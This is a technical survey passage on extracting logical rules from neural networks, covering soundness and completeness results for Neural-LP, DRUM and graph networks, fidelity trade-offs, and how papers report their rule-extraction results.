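Tena Cucala and colleagues investigated whether extracted rules could be complete for Neural-LP, a model that Yang, Yang and Cohen introduced in 2017. Neural-LP learns rules over knowledge graphs, collections of facts that link named objects. The model has its own extraction algorithm, and several later systems build on it.

Neural-LP learns chain rules, whose bodies form a path from one object to another. One example is

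diagnose(x, y) ← contact(x, z) ∧ diagnose(z, y)

The path runs from patient x to a contact z, and from z to the contact's diagnosis y. The model stores each relation as a matrix with a 1 wherever two objects are linked, and multiplying these matrices counts the paths between objects. Training sets a weight for each relation at each step, and the weight of a rule is the product of the weights along its path. Tena Cucala and colleagues showed that the model's confidence in a fact is

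confidence = sum over all rules of (weight of the rule × number of paths that match its body)

The model predicts the fact if its confidence exceeds a classification threshold, β. (The model can build the same rule in several ways, and the sum then includes each version with its own weight.)

The extraction algorithm lists the chain rules up to the model's maximum length and keeps those with a weight above an extraction threshold, γ. If γ is at least β, the extracted rules are sound. When an extracted rule fires, its body matches at least one path, so the rule adds at least its own weight to the confidence. That weight is greater than γ and therefore greater than β. No weight is negative, so the other rules can't reduce the confidence, and the model predicts the same fact.

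If γ is lower than β, the algorithm may keep a rule that can't exceed β on its own. Tena Cucala and colleagues give the example of a model where β is 0.5 and the only rule has a weight of 0.5. One matching path gives a confidence of exactly 0.5, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so the model predicts nothing. With a γ of 0.4, the algorithm extracts the rule, which then derives a fact the model doesn't predict.

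Setting γ to 0 makes the rules complete, because a confidence above 0 requires at least one matching rule with a positive weight. But Neural-LP calculates its weights with the softmax function, which never gives exactly 0. The algorithm would then extract every possible chain rule, and these rules would derive every relation between any two objects connected by a short enough path.

### A model that no Datalog program matches

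No choice of γ makes the rules both sound and complete for every Neural-LP model. Tena Cucala and colleagues proved a stronger result, that some Neural-LP models match no Datalog program at all, so no extraction algorithm can succeed on them. Their proof uses abstract relations, but it also works with the medical rule above. Suppose this is the model's only rule, with a weight of 0.5, and β is 0.75. The proof compares two datasets:

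- D₁: Alice has been in contact with Bob, and Bob has a diagnosis of flu.
- D₂: the same two facts, and Alice has also been in contact with Carol, who has a diagnosis of flu too.

In D₁, one path leads from Alice to flu, so the confidence is 0.5 and the model predicts nothing. In D₂, two paths lead from Alice to flu, one through Bob and one through Carol, so the confidence is 1.0 and the model predicts flu for Alice.

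Suppose that some Datalog program is faithful to this model. It must then derive flu for Alice from D₂. Replacing "Carol" with "Bob" throughout D₂ makes the two additional facts copies of the first two, which turns D₂ into D₁. The derivation still works, because every fact it used is still present, possibly under a new name. (The program must not mention Carol by name, but a finite program leaves some names unused, and we can use one of those instead of "Carol".) So the program also derives flu for Alice from D₁, where the model predicts nothing. This makes the program unsound, which contradicts the assumption that it is faithful.

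The proof works because a Datalog rule can require that a path exists but can't count paths. Even if a rule's body mentions two contacts, both variables can stand for the same person, Bob. So any Datalog program for this model either derives flu from a single path, which is unsound, or misses the prediction the model makes when there are two paths.

### How much the extracted rules miss

The proof doesn't show how large the gap is in trained models, so Tena Cucala and colleagues measured it. They trained models with rules of up to three steps on twelve benchmark datasets, four from each of three collections. They set γ equal to β, which gives the largest rule set that the soundness theorem covers. They then applied the rules and the model to the same test data. On the FB15K-237 and NELL-995 datasets, the rules often derived less than 3% of the facts that the model predicted. On WN18RR, they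 typically derived between 5% and 30%.

The share depended strongly on the threshold. On the first FB15K-237 dataset, it fell from 4.2% at a threshold of 0.001 to 0.089% at 0.01. At 0.5, it was 0.0% on all twelve datasets. The weight of a rule in these models is a product of seven numbers, most of them below 0.5, and 0.5⁷ is about 0.008. At a threshold of 0.01, the algorithm discards a rule of that weight. But if two paths match the rule, the confidence is 0.016, which is above the threshold, so the model predicts the fact.

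Tena Cucala and colleagues calculated these percentages by dividing the number of facts the rules derived by the number the model predicted. This ratio can be misleading if the rules are unsound. For example, set A concludes 1 on eight inputs and the unit outputs 1 on eight, so the ratio is 100%, although set A misses 0111 and wrongly includes 1000. If the rules are sound, every fact they derive is also one of the model's predictions, so the ratio is the share of predictions that the rules capture. A tester therefore needs to establish soundness before using the ratio. Any figure below 100% then proves that the rules are incomplete, but 100% on one dataset doesn't prove that they are complete on others.

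### Replacing sums with maxima

Tena Cucala and colleagues solved the problem with a modified model, max-Neural-LP, which replaces every sum in the calculation with a maximum. The confidence in a fact is then the weight of the strongest rule that matches at least one path. With a rule weight of 0.5, two contacts with flu give a confidence of 0.5, the same as one contact does. The model predicts a fact only if at least one rule with a weight above β matches, and the original extraction algorithm with γ = β keeps exactly those rules. The extracted rules are therefore faithful to every max-Neural-LP model. These rules don't explain a Neural-LP model that is already in use, because that model still counts paths.

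Tena Cucala and colleagues describe the predictive performance of the two versions as comparable. They report the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of true facts that a model predicts). On the four FB15K-237 datasets, max-Neural-LP scored 0.4 to 5 points higher than Neural-LP. Some of the other differences were much larger. On the fourth NELL-995 dataset, max-Neural-LP's F1 score was 60.7% and Neural-LP's was 12.3%. On the second WN18RR dataset, max-Neural-LP's accuracy was 26.8%, compared with 48.4% for Neural-LP.

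Both versions scored below 50% accuracy on every WN18RR dataset. The test sets contained equal numbers of true and false facts, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 50%. The researchers explain that both models produced many false positives on these datasets, and that many true facts in the benchmarks link objects more than three steps apart, which neither model can predict. The experiments support the claim that faithful extraction need not greatly reduce performance compared with Neural-LP, but they don't show that the extracted rules are accurate.

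### DRUM and rules that can count

*DRUM* (2019) introduced a related model that adds up the results of several sub-models and can follow relations backwards, as in parent(x, y) ← child(y, x). To judge its rules, human annotators went down a ranked list and marked the first that seemed wrong. The paper criticises Neural-LP for giving high confidence to the rule that anyone's brother is also their son. But if the model relies on this rule, a faithful rule set must include it, so the annotators' judgments don't test soundness or completeness.

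Wang and colleagues showed that DRUM also multiplies rule weights by numbers of paths, and that the same two results hold: the extracted rules are sound if γ is at least β, and some DRUM models match no Datalog program. On the twelve benchmarks, the rules from the standard algorithm derived less than 7% of the predicted facts.

They then made faithful extraction possible for every DRUM model by adding inequalities to Datalog. For the model in the proof above, the extracted rule would be

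diagnose(x, y) ← contact(x, z₁) ∧ diagnose(z₁, y) ∧ contact(x, z₂) ∧ diagnose(z₂, y) ∧ z₁ ≠ z₂

This rule fires on D₂ but not on D₁, as it must to match the model. It assumes that different names refer to different people. Replacing "Carol" with "Bob" now breaks the derivation, so the impossibility proof no longer applies.

A dataset can contain any number of matching paths, but the rules only need to count them up to a limit. Once a rule with weight w matches ⌊β/w⌋ + 1 paths, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, those matches alone exceed the threshold β. With a weight of 0.5 and a β of 0.75, two paths are enough. The extraction algorithm tries every combination of rule bodies and path counts up to these limits, and keeps those whose total weight exceeds β.

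The output is finite but can be very large. With a weight of 0.008 and a β of 0.5, a two-step rule needs 63 matching paths, so its extracted version contains 63 copies of the body and 1,953 inequalities. The number of possible combinations of bodies is an even bigger problem. Nine relations, each usable in both directions, produce 342 bodies of one or two conditions, which can be combined in more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways.

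Wang and colleagues offer two practical alternatives. One extracts rules for a particular dataset. For each fact the model predicts on that dataset, the algorithm collects all the paths between the fact's two objects and turns them into a single rule. The rules are sound on every dataset and derive all of the model's predictions on the chosen one. Extraction took less than three minutes on every benchmark, but if the data change, the model may make predictions that the extracted rules don't derive.

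The alternative is to restrict the model, as in max-Neural-LP. SMDRUM uses maxima within each sub-model but still adds up the sub-models. Datalog rules without inequalities can match it exactly, but extracting them takes exponential time. MMDRUM uses maxima throughout, so simple chain rules are enough to match it and extraction is fast. But it can't learn a rule that requires two separate links between the same objects, such as "if x was born in y and lives in y, then x is a citizen of y". The table gives average F1 scores, calculated from the published results for the four datasets in each collection and for a separate dataset of family relations.

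| Model | Rules that match it exactly | FB15k-237 | NELL-995 | WN18RR | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRUM | Datalog with inequalities | 54% | 74% | 67% | 89% |
| SMDRUM | Datalog rules that combine several chains | 53% | 73% | 61% | 90% |
| MMDRUM | chain rules | 53% | 61% | 57% | 93% |

The restrictions made little difference on FB15k-237 and slightly improved the scores on the family data. On WN18RR, MMDRUM lost ten points. Its lower average on NELL-995 comes entirely from one dataset, on which it scored 32% and DRUM scored 85%. A developer can therefore test whether a particular task needs the more expressive model.

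### Complete programs for graph networks

The soundness check for graph neural networks can also produce a complete rule set if a finite class of rules contains all those needed to reproduce the network's predictions. The complete set then consists of every sound rule in the class. Morris and colleagues proved this for networks that predict links, have no negative weights, and take the maximum over each object's neighbours. The scoring function must meet the same condition as in the soundness check.

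Their proof constructs a rule for each predicted link between two objects. In each layer, only the neighbours that supply a maximum affect the result, and their number is limited. The rule's body describes these neighbours, with variables in place of names. The rule is sound because additional facts can't lower the score.

These rules are tree-like. The body describes the surroundings of x and the surroundings of y separately, and the two parts share no variables, because the network computes each object's list before it compares them. This exposes a serious limitation. Suppose the following rule is sound for such a network:

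citizenOf(x, y) ← livesIn(x, z) ∧ cityIn(z, y)

Then a more general tree-like rule must also be sound, such as

citizenOf(x, y) ← livesIn(x, z₁) ∧ cityIn(z₂, y)

This second rule makes everyone who lives anywhere a citizen of every country that has a city. A tester who checked only the first rule would find it sound and might conclude that the network had learned something sensible. A complete rule set would include the second rule and so reveal the problem.

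For networks that add up their neighbours' values, Morris and colleagues use the same idea as Wang and colleagues. They calculate how many neighbours can matter before the result stops changing, and add inequalities that let the rules count up to that number. This requires a scoring function such as RESCAL or DistMult with non-negative weights. In both cases, extraction is possible in principle but rarely feasible in practice. With nine relations, two layers and 50 channels, the rules for a network that takes maxima may need up to 900 neighbours for x alone.

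### Rules for real-valued outputs

Wurm examines what a set of rules determines without reference to a particular network. The set is consistent if some network obeys every rule, and exhaustive if the rules allow at most one output for each input. For a network with a single input x, the rules "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" and "if x ≥ 0, the output is 0" are consistent and exhaustive, because only the constant function 0 obeys them. Without the second rule, the set would not be exhaustive, because a ReLU unit would also obey it. The rules "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" and "if x is between −1 and 1, the output is 1" contradict each other at x = 0 and do not determine the output at x = 2.

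An exhaustive rule set that is sound for a network is also complete, because the only output it allows for each input is the network's own. Exhaustiveness without soundness reveals little about the network. For example, Set B with the additional rule "otherwise 0" allows exactly one output for each input, but that output is wrong for four inputs. A contradiction between rules is more informative because it proves that at least one of them is false, whatever the network. Wurm showed that checking whether propositional rules are exhaustive, or whether they are free of contradictions, is co-NP-hard, so neither check is easy even though it leaves out the network.

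Wurm's main theorem on the subject is that if a finite set of propositional, oblique or M-of-N rules is consistent and exhaustive for a ReLU network, the network computes a constant function. The bodies of k rules divide the inputs into at most 2ᵏ regions, according to which bodies hold. The same heads apply throughout a region, so if they allow only one output, every input in the region gets that output. The network therefore has a finite number of different outputs. Because a ReLU network is continuous, it can't jump from one value to another, so its output must be the same everywhere.

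Wurm's own proof alters the network instead. If the output isn't constant, there is a small region where the output varies but each rule's body holds either everywhere or nowhere. A modified network can shift inputs slightly within this region before processing them. This changes its outputs there, but only to values the original network produces elsewhere in the region, so it satisfies the same rules. For example, the rule "if x is between 1 and 2, the output is between 1 and 2" holds for a network that outputs x, and still holds if the network is altered to output 1.75 when x is 1.5.

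The theorem applies only to rules whose heads refer only to the output, although Wurm presents it as a limit on extracted rules in general. A statement such as "the output equals 2x" relates the output to the input and can specify infinitely many values. The formulas extracted from Łukasiewicz networks also relate outputs to inputs, so the theorem doesn't rule them out. A user may not need exact values. If a network outputs x for inputs between 0 and 1, ten rules are enough to specify its output to within 0.1.

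The theorem also doesn't rule out complete rules for a classifier, whose output jumps between a finite number of values. If we turn the network that outputs x into a classifier with a threshold of 0.5, the rules "if x ≥ 0.5, then 1" and "if x < 0.5, then 0" describe it completely. Every ReLU classifier has a finite, faithful set of oblique rules because, for each combination of active and inactive units, linear inequalities can describe the inputs that the network assigns to each class.

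Propositional rules can't always match a network exactly when the inputs are real numbers. If a classifier outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, the boundary between the classes is a slanted line, which a finite number of interval conditions can only approximate with steps. Exact rules always exist for yes-or-no inputs, because each combination of inputs can have its own rule if necessary. *NN2Rules* extracts exact rule lists from whole networks with such inputs, but these lists can become far too long to read.

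## Why a rule set can pass one test and fail another

Fidelity measures how often the rules and the network disagree, in either direction. Soundness and completeness each forbid even rare disagreements in one direction but allow any number in the other. So a rule set can do well on one test and badly on another.

### The disagreement identity

With two classes and a default class of 0, every input falls into one of four groups.

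| | Network outputs 1 | Network outputs 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A rule concludes 1 | agreement | soundness failure |
| No rule fires, so the default gives 0 | completeness failure | agreement |

The earlier formula for fidelity, rearranged, gives the disagreement rate as the sum of the two failure probabilities:

1 − fidelity = P(R \ N) + P(N \ R)

If the rules are sound, R \ N is empty and the first term is 0 under every distribution. If they are complete, the second term is also 0 under every distribution. A faithful rule set therefore has 100% fidelity under every distribution.

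A fidelity of 100% under one distribution doesn't always prove that the rules are faithful. It shows only that the disagreements have a total probability of 0 under that distribution, which proves the rules faithful if the inputs are finite in number and each has a positive probability. A score of 100% on a sample proves even less. Set A, which is neither sound nor complete, would score 100% on a sample of the fourteen inputs other than 1000 and 0111.

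The identity also gives a lower bound on fidelity. A sound rule set disagrees with the network only on inputs where the network outputs 1, so its fidelity is at least 1 − P(N). If the network outputs 1 on 1% of inputs, every sound rule set, even an empty one, has a fidelity of at least 99%. A complete rule set has a fidelity of at least P(N), which is only 1% in this example.

Without the default class, a rule set is either both sound and complete or neither. In a decision tree with rules for every class, for example, every input reaches a leaf, and each leaf is a rule for some class. If the tree concludes 1 where the network outputs 0, its rules for class 1 are unsound and its rules for class 0 are incomplete.

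### The four rule sets compared

The next table compares the four rule sets for the example unit, first with all sixteen inputs equally likely, then with the input 1000 impossible and the other fifteen equally likely. The table includes two extreme rule sets. Each rule set captures the same number of positive outputs in both cases, because the unit outputs 0 on 1000.

| Rule set | Conditions | Positive outputs captured | Rule conclusions that are right | Fidelity | Conclusions right if 1000 is impossible | Fidelity if 1000 is impossible |
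|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | 0/8 | none drawn | 8/16 | none drawn | 7/15 |
| A | 1 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 14/16 | 7/7 | 14/15 |
| B | 2 | 4/8 | 4/4 | 12/16 | 4/4 | 11/15 |
| C | 4 | 8/8 | 8/9 | 15/16 | 8/8 | 15/15 |
| D | 9 | 8/8 | 8/8 | 16/16 | 8/8 | 15/15 |
| Always 1 | 0 | 8/8 | 8/16 | 8/16 | 8/15 | 8/15 |

Choosing the rule set with the highest fidelity would miss the sound one, set B. Its fidelity is 12/16, while set C, which is unsound, has 15/16. Set A is neither sound nor complete, and it also scores higher than set B.

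A method that rewards high fidelity and short rules tends to produce unsound rules. The best single rule for the unit is "if a, then 1", which has one condition and a fidelity of 14/16. The best single sound rule needs two conditions and has a fidelity of 12/16. A rule with fewer conditions fires on more inputs, and the extra outputs it captures can outweigh a few wrong conclusions.

Set D has nine conditions and set C has only four. The extra five serve only to rule out the input 1000, so they are unnecessary if 1000 can't occur. Leaving 1000 out also lowers set B's fidelity from 75% to 73.3%, because set B agreed with the unit on that input.

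Soundness alone doesn't guarantee high fidelity. *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020) claims that a method shown to be sound will provably converge to high fidelity. This is true of a method that keeps adding sound rules until it has captured every positive output, because each such rule can only remove disagreements. Adding "a and c", "a and d" and "b and c and d" to set B raises its fidelity from 12/16 to 14/16, 15/16 and then 16/16. But a sound method can also stop at set B, which leaves fidelity at 75%.

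*Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019) gives a more extreme case. A hidden unit receives the same large weight from each of n yes-or-no inputs, so it is almost certain to switch on if any input is 1. An existing extraction algorithm produces the rule that the unit is on exactly when all n inputs are 1. The rule is almost always right when all the inputs are 1, but with ten inputs and every combination equally likely, it agrees with the unit only about 0.15% of the time. The rule "at least 1 of the 10 inputs is 1" would match the unit almost perfectly. Odense chose rules of this form, called M-of-N rules, because single "and" rules miss so many cases.

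A user can also combine a sound set with a complete set. The unit outputs 1 if any rule in set B fires, and 0 if no rule in set C fires. These two checks use six conditions in total and determine the output for eleven of the sixteen inputs. The user can run the network on the other five.

### The length of an exact rule list

In trained networks, an exact rule list can be many times longer than an approximate one. *NN2Rules* builds its exact lists by finding the conditions under which each ReLU unit is active and the linear function the unit then computes. Its example is a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). Each tomato has exactly one colour and one size, so the two hidden units simplify to

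h₁ = ReLU(3·red + medium + big − 3)

h₂ = ReLU(red + medium + big − 1)

Both h₁ and h₂ are 1 for a red tomato of medium or big size and 0 for any other tomato. The output is "ripe" if h₁ + h₂ is at least 1, so the exact rules are "if red and medium, then ripe" and "if red and big, then ripe".

The experiments used four datasets and networks with two hidden layers of six and three units. The full list contains every rule for the positive class, and the shortened list keeps only those that apply to at least one training example. Because the full list is exact, the shortened list is sound, and it can disagree with the network only by missing inputs that the network classifies as positive.

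| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules in full list | Rules in shortened list | Fidelity of shortened list | Its fidelity on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The full lists score 100% in the last two columns. Removing 96% of the rules lowers fidelity by less than one point on the income data, but removing only 19 of 182 rules lowers it by 5.5 points on the car data. The number of rules removed is therefore a poor guide to how much fidelity is lost.

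The more serious loss is in the last column, where the shortened lists reproduce only about half of the network's errors on test examples from the nursery and car data. Because these lists err only by omission, every network error they miss is a false positive, such as an unacceptable car classified as acceptable. The percentages are rough because they rest on few errors. They are consistent with the lists reproducing 17 of 32 errors for the nursery data and 7 of 13 for the cars. *NN2Rules* concludes that users can safely prune its lists to make them easier to understand. That is reasonable for learning the network's typical behavior, but not for finding its mistakes.

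Part of the length comes from the method rather than the network. *NN2Rules* fixes the order of the features, and a rule that uses one feature must also use all the earlier ones. For the example unit, the order a, b, c, d would give four rules with thirteen conditions in total, and the reverse order would give seven rules with twenty-seven. Set D describes the same unit with nine conditions. On the income data, the full list of rules is about seven times as long as a list of all the distinct positive training examples.

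### An exact tree and a compact one

A rule set can be exact with fewer rules if its conditions use weighted sums of the inputs. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) presents an exact method and an approximate one for ReLU networks. The exact method, EC-DT, builds a tree that tests whether each hidden unit is active. Once a path has fixed the state of every unit, the network is linear, and one more inequality decides the class. The method then discards paths whose conditions contradict each other.

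The approximate method, Extended C-Net, builds the same kind of tree but stops before the last hidden layer. It trains an ordinary decision tree with the program C5 to predict the class from the values in that layer, which is the only approximate step. It then rewrites the tree's conditions in terms of the inputs.

Nguyen and colleagues tested both methods on twenty tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of five units each. EC-DT had 100% fidelity on every task. The table shows averages for eight of the tasks, with the number of conditions per rule in brackets.

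| Task | Fidelity of Extended C-Net | Rules, Extended C-Net | Rules, EC-DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 99.8% | 3.9 (6.5) | 45.7 (11) |
| Occupancy | 99.96% | 2.1 (6.0) | 13.5 (11) |
| Skin | 92.6% | 7.7 (5.3) | 28.9 (11) |
| HIGGS | 86.8% | 43.1 (9.3) | 109.9 (11) |
| Wall-following, 2 inputs | 98.4% | 18.9 (7.2) | 12.2 (9) |
| Wall-following, 4 inputs | 99.6% | 21.7 (7.6) | 16.5 (9) |
| Sheepdog, collecting | 99.45% | 136.5 (3.7) | 232 (9) |
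| Sheepdog, driving | 98.3% | 347 (4.1) | 282 (9) |

On the banknote data, the exact tree has about twenty times as many conditions as the approximate one, and its fidelity is 0.2 points higher. But on both wall-following tasks, the exact tree has fewer rules and fewer conditions. This is probably because C5 tests one hidden unit at a time, so it may need several steps to imitate a slanted boundary that the exact tree describes with one inequality.

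The number of rules is also a poor guide to how readable they are. In the skin task, a network uses colour to classify part of a photograph as human skin or not. One rule from an ordinary C5 tree classifies it as skin if blue is above 92, green is at most 157 and red is above 231. The exact tree's rule has eleven inequalities, such as −0.47·blue + 1.51·green + 0.04·red > −5.23. Few people could apply this rule in their heads. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing the rules as regions on a colour map instead.

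Nguyen and colleagues also describe pruning the trees after building them. The argument that EC-DT is exact applies to the tree before pruning, and the 100% figure for the pruned tree comes from testing.

### Fidelity and complexity layer by layer

Comparing two rule sets shows only two points on the trade-off between length and fidelity. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* warns against judging an extraction method at a single point. Odense measured many points on this trade-off for individual units in deep networks, one layer at a time.

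For each unit, Odense searched for the M-of-N rule with the lowest value of

error + β × complexity

The error is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree. Odense bases complexity on the number of conditions needed to write the rule using only "and" and "or". An M-of-N rule needs M × C(N, M) conditions, where C(N, M) is the number of ways to choose M conditions from N. Complexity is the logarithm of this count, scaled so that the longest possible rule scores 1. Raising β produces shorter rules. The search found four rules for one unit in the first layer of a network that recognises clothing.

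| Rule | Conditions when written out | Complexity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 | 67.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 6 | 0.099 | 90.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 12 | 0.138 | 92.3% |
| 3 of 6 | 60 | 0.227 | 93.9% |

The first few conditions improve fidelity most. The unit has 25 inputs, but Odense reports no longer rule for it.

Odense then compared three networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. In two of them, only the last layer had rules that were both short and accurate. The layer before it was the hardest to describe, and removing the penalty on rule length didn't solve this. Odense suggests that many inputs to this layer each have too little effect to be included in a rule but together have a large effect. In the third network, which had learned most of its layers without labels, no M-of-N rule of any length described the last layer accurately. Low fidelity can therefore mean that the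 form of the rules is unsuitable, in which case allowing more of them would not help.

For the last layer of one digit-recognition network, a small penalty cut average complexity from 0.7 to 0.06 while lowering fidelity only from 99.6% to 98.7%. With 128 inputs per unit, this cuts the number of written-out conditions from roughly 10²⁷ to a few hundred. But the measure exaggerates the difference, because a reader would see the M-of-N rule itself, which never lists more than 128 conditions. The fidelity figures should also be compared with a baseline of about 90%, since there are ten digits and a rule that never fires would agree with a typical output unit about that often.

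These figures describe single units, not a rule set for a whole network. If ten rules each disagree with their units on 1.3% of inputs, up to 13% of inputs could produce an error in at least one rule. Odense also gave each layer's rules the true values from the layer below. If they had instead received the conclusions of the rules below, errors would have accumulated from layer to layer.

Better rules than these may also exist. On a small network for rating cars, CORELS reached 93.4%, while Odense's search reached 90.3% at similar complexity. CORELS is slower, but it guarantees the best rule list within its search space.

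### Choosing a criterion by purpose

Certifying a behavior means guaranteeing that the network will do a particular thing in specified circumstances, such as refusing every applicant who has no income and has defaulted before. Only the rule that states the behavior has to be sound. Set B can be used to certify that the example unit outputs 1 whenever a and b are both 1. Set C has higher fidelity but can't be used to certify that the unit outputs 1 whenever a is 1, because that is false.

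The most serious weakness of certification is that a rule set can be sound while describing very little of the network's behavior. A method that keeps only the rules it can prove may leave out most of what the network does, as happened with Neural-LP. A certifier should therefore specify the required behavior before checking it, rather than certify whatever rules the extraction method produced. The check may then fail because the network has real exceptions, and retraining can reduce accuracy, as it did when R-GCNs gained sound rules. For large networks there may be no proof either way. *Neurosymbolic AI* notes that soundness usually comes with exponential complexity, so the only available evidence may be a measure of fidelity, which can show that exceptions are rare but can't rule them out.

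Auditing for unwanted behavior requires completeness. If a rule looks suspicious, the auditor can search for inputs on which it fires and run the network on them. A false alarm wastes some time, but a missing rule leaves the auditor with nothing to investigate. In the earlier case where the correct label is the value of a, the rule that exposes the unit's fault is in the complete sets C and D but not in sets A and B. For the same reason, the shortened lists in *NN2Rules* miss about half of the network's errors on two datasets.

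A complete list of rules may be too long for anyone to read. No auditor will study 12,802 rules about income, and the short alternative "always 1" is complete but useless. A program can search a long list for rules that depend on a particular feature, such as whether a person's native country is the US, which the income data record. But such a search finds only what the auditor already suspects, and an audit should also find problems nobody has thought of. Completeness also covers only the network's inputs. The researchers removed race from the income data, so no rule can mention it, even if other features are closely related to it.

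Rules that replace a network and must behave the same way need high fidelity on the inputs they will receive, but they need not be sound or complete. For example, when ones are rare, the incomplete set B has higher fidelity than the complete set C. If the rules only have to give correct answers, Zhou's dilemma applies and accuracy is the better criterion.

The rules should also be fitted to realistic inputs. *NeuroRule* (2026) reports that rules evolved only on synthetic inputs were less accurate than rules evolved on real data. If the rules don't cover every input, the tester must include the fallback in the test, because fidelity on the uncovered inputs depends entirely on it. *Bern2Edge*, which prepares rules to replace a network on small devices, can raise coverage from 77.6–89.5% of test inputs to 89.9–95.8% by accepting more rules, but the rest still go to the fallback.

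Even on realistic inputs, average fidelity can hide a few disagreements that do great damage. In the sheepdog tasks, Nguyen and colleagues trained networks to steer a simulated dog that collects sheep and drives them to a target. For collecting, the approximate rules from Extended C-Net agreed with the network on 99.45% of random states. Yet in one situation where the best move was north, the exact tree sent the dog north and the approximate rules sent it south. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the approximate rules' lower success rate and slower completion of the task to such differences. Random states also differ from those a dog reaches while herding, so a tester should let the rules control the dog, measure fidelity on the resulting states, and count how often the task fails.

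## Reporting the results and reading other people's reports

Most readers of a paper on rule extraction will never repeat its tests, so they have to judge the rules by what the paper reports. Papers differ in which criteria they cover and what evidence they give. The table compares eight papers.

| Work | Year | Criteria | Evidence | Inputs | Answer when no rule fires | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
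| Craven and Shavlik | 1995 | fidelity, accuracy | sample | held-out examples, four datasets | not needed: every input reaches a leaf | at most 15 questions |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 2020 | fidelity | exact construction for one method, sample for both | twenty tasks | not needed: every input reaches a leaf | 2 to 347 rules on eight tasks |
| *NN2Rules* | 2022 | fidelity | exact construction for full lists, sample for shortened ones | four datasets | negative class | 134 to 12,802 rules |
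| Morris and colleagues | 2025 | soundness, accuracy | proof for soundness, sample for accuracy | every dataset for soundness, benchmarks for accuracy | no new fact | 177,806 sound rules for one model |
| Morris and Horrocks | 2025 | soundness, accuracy | proof for soundness, sample for accuracy | every dataset for soundness, benchmarks for accuracy | no new fact | under one sound rule on average on two datasets |
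| *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* | 2026 | accuracy, similarity of formula and unit | exact construction for some networks, sample for accuracy | six benchmarks | not needed: a formula always has a value | one formula per network |
| *xDNN(ASP)* | 2026 | accuracy of network and of rules | sample | two synthetic datasets | class 1 in its worked example | no rule count |
| *Bern2Edge* | 2026 | fidelity, accuracy, input coverage | sample | test examples from several datasets | a small decision tree | 24 to 85 rules |

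In this group, the papers that prove soundness don't report fidelity, and those that measure fidelity on a sample don't check whether each rule holds without exception. Only an exact construction covers both properties, so a reader can't rank the methods by their published figures.

The 2023 systematic review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues also doesn't show how often researchers report each criterion, because it defines the criteria without recording which papers used them. They sorted 81 extraction methods by type and found that 78 describe the whole network rather than a single decision.

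### Bounds on fidelity from two accuracies

Some papers, such as *xDNN(ASP)*, report the accuracy of the network and of the rules but not how often the two agree. The method in *xDNN(ASP)* trains decision trees to predict the class from the last hidden layer, then to predict each condition in those trees from the layer below, and so on down to the inputs. It writes the result as a logic program, whose answers would ideally match the network's outputs. The program has exactly one answer set for each input, so it always gives a definite answer, but that answer may differ from the network's. The paper defines fidelity by comparing the two accuracies and doesn't count the examples on which the outputs agree.

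The two accuracies still limit the possible fidelity. In the earlier example from this paper, accuracies of 96.3% for the network and 94% for the rules allowed any fidelity from 90.3% to 97.7%. With two classes, the rules and the network disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so fidelity depends on how many errors they share.

In general, let e_N be the error rate of the network, e_R the error rate of the rules, and b the share of inputs that both get wrong. With two classes,

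fidelity = 1 − e_N − e_R + 2b

Since b can't be negative or exceed the smaller error rate,

1 − e_N − e_R ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |e_N − e_R|

These bounds also hold with more than two classes. They assume that the rules and the network were tested on the same inputs. With two classes, readers could calculate the exact fidelity if a paper also reported b.

The next table applies the bounds to four of the published results. In the XOR dataset, the correct label depends on two features, and in the modified version it depends on three. The ratio is the rules' accuracy divided by the network's.

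| Dataset and design | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Ratio | Lowest possible fidelity | Highest possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, design 1 | 96.3% | 94.0% | 97.6% | 90.3% | 97.7% |
| XOR, design 2 | 95.2% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 89.2% | 98.8% |
| Modified XOR, design 1 | 91.9% | 83.4% | 90.8% | 75.3% | 91.5% |
| Modified XOR, design 4 | 90.3% | 80.7% | 89.4% | 71.0% | 90.4% |

The ratio is close to the highest possible fidelity in every row, so a reader who mistakes it for the fidelity assumes nearly the best case. The ratio can also rise without any improvement in the rules. They have the same accuracy in the first two rows, but the ratio is higher in the second because that network makes more errors. On the modified data, the rules might disagree with the first network on one example in twelve or on one in four.

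Reports are better when they compare the rules with the true labels and with the network's outputs separately. *Interpreting Deep Learning Model Using Rule-based Method* (Wang, Wang and Tang, 2020) does this, calling the first comparison predictivity and the second fidelity.

### Which network and which inputs

A paper that measures fidelity directly can still leave it unclear which network the rules were compared with. *Bern2Edge* trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher", then extracts rules from the student. On a two-class task with gamma-ray telescope data, it reports a fidelity of 91.8% for 44 rules, compared with 89.4% for 396 rules from ECLAIRE. The caption of the results table refers to the "baseline network" and the text to the "underlying network", so the reported fidelity could be measured against either the teacher or the student.

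This matters to anyone who already uses the teacher. Suppose the rules agree with the student on 91.8% of inputs and the student agrees with the teacher on 95%. If the two kinds of disagreement never occur on the same input, the rules agree with the teacher on only 86.8%.

Comparing rule lengths also requires care. The 44 rules average 1.86 conditions each and ECLAIRE's average 3.82, but a condition in *Bern2Edge* limits a weighted sum of up to three inputs, which is harder to read than a limit on a single input.

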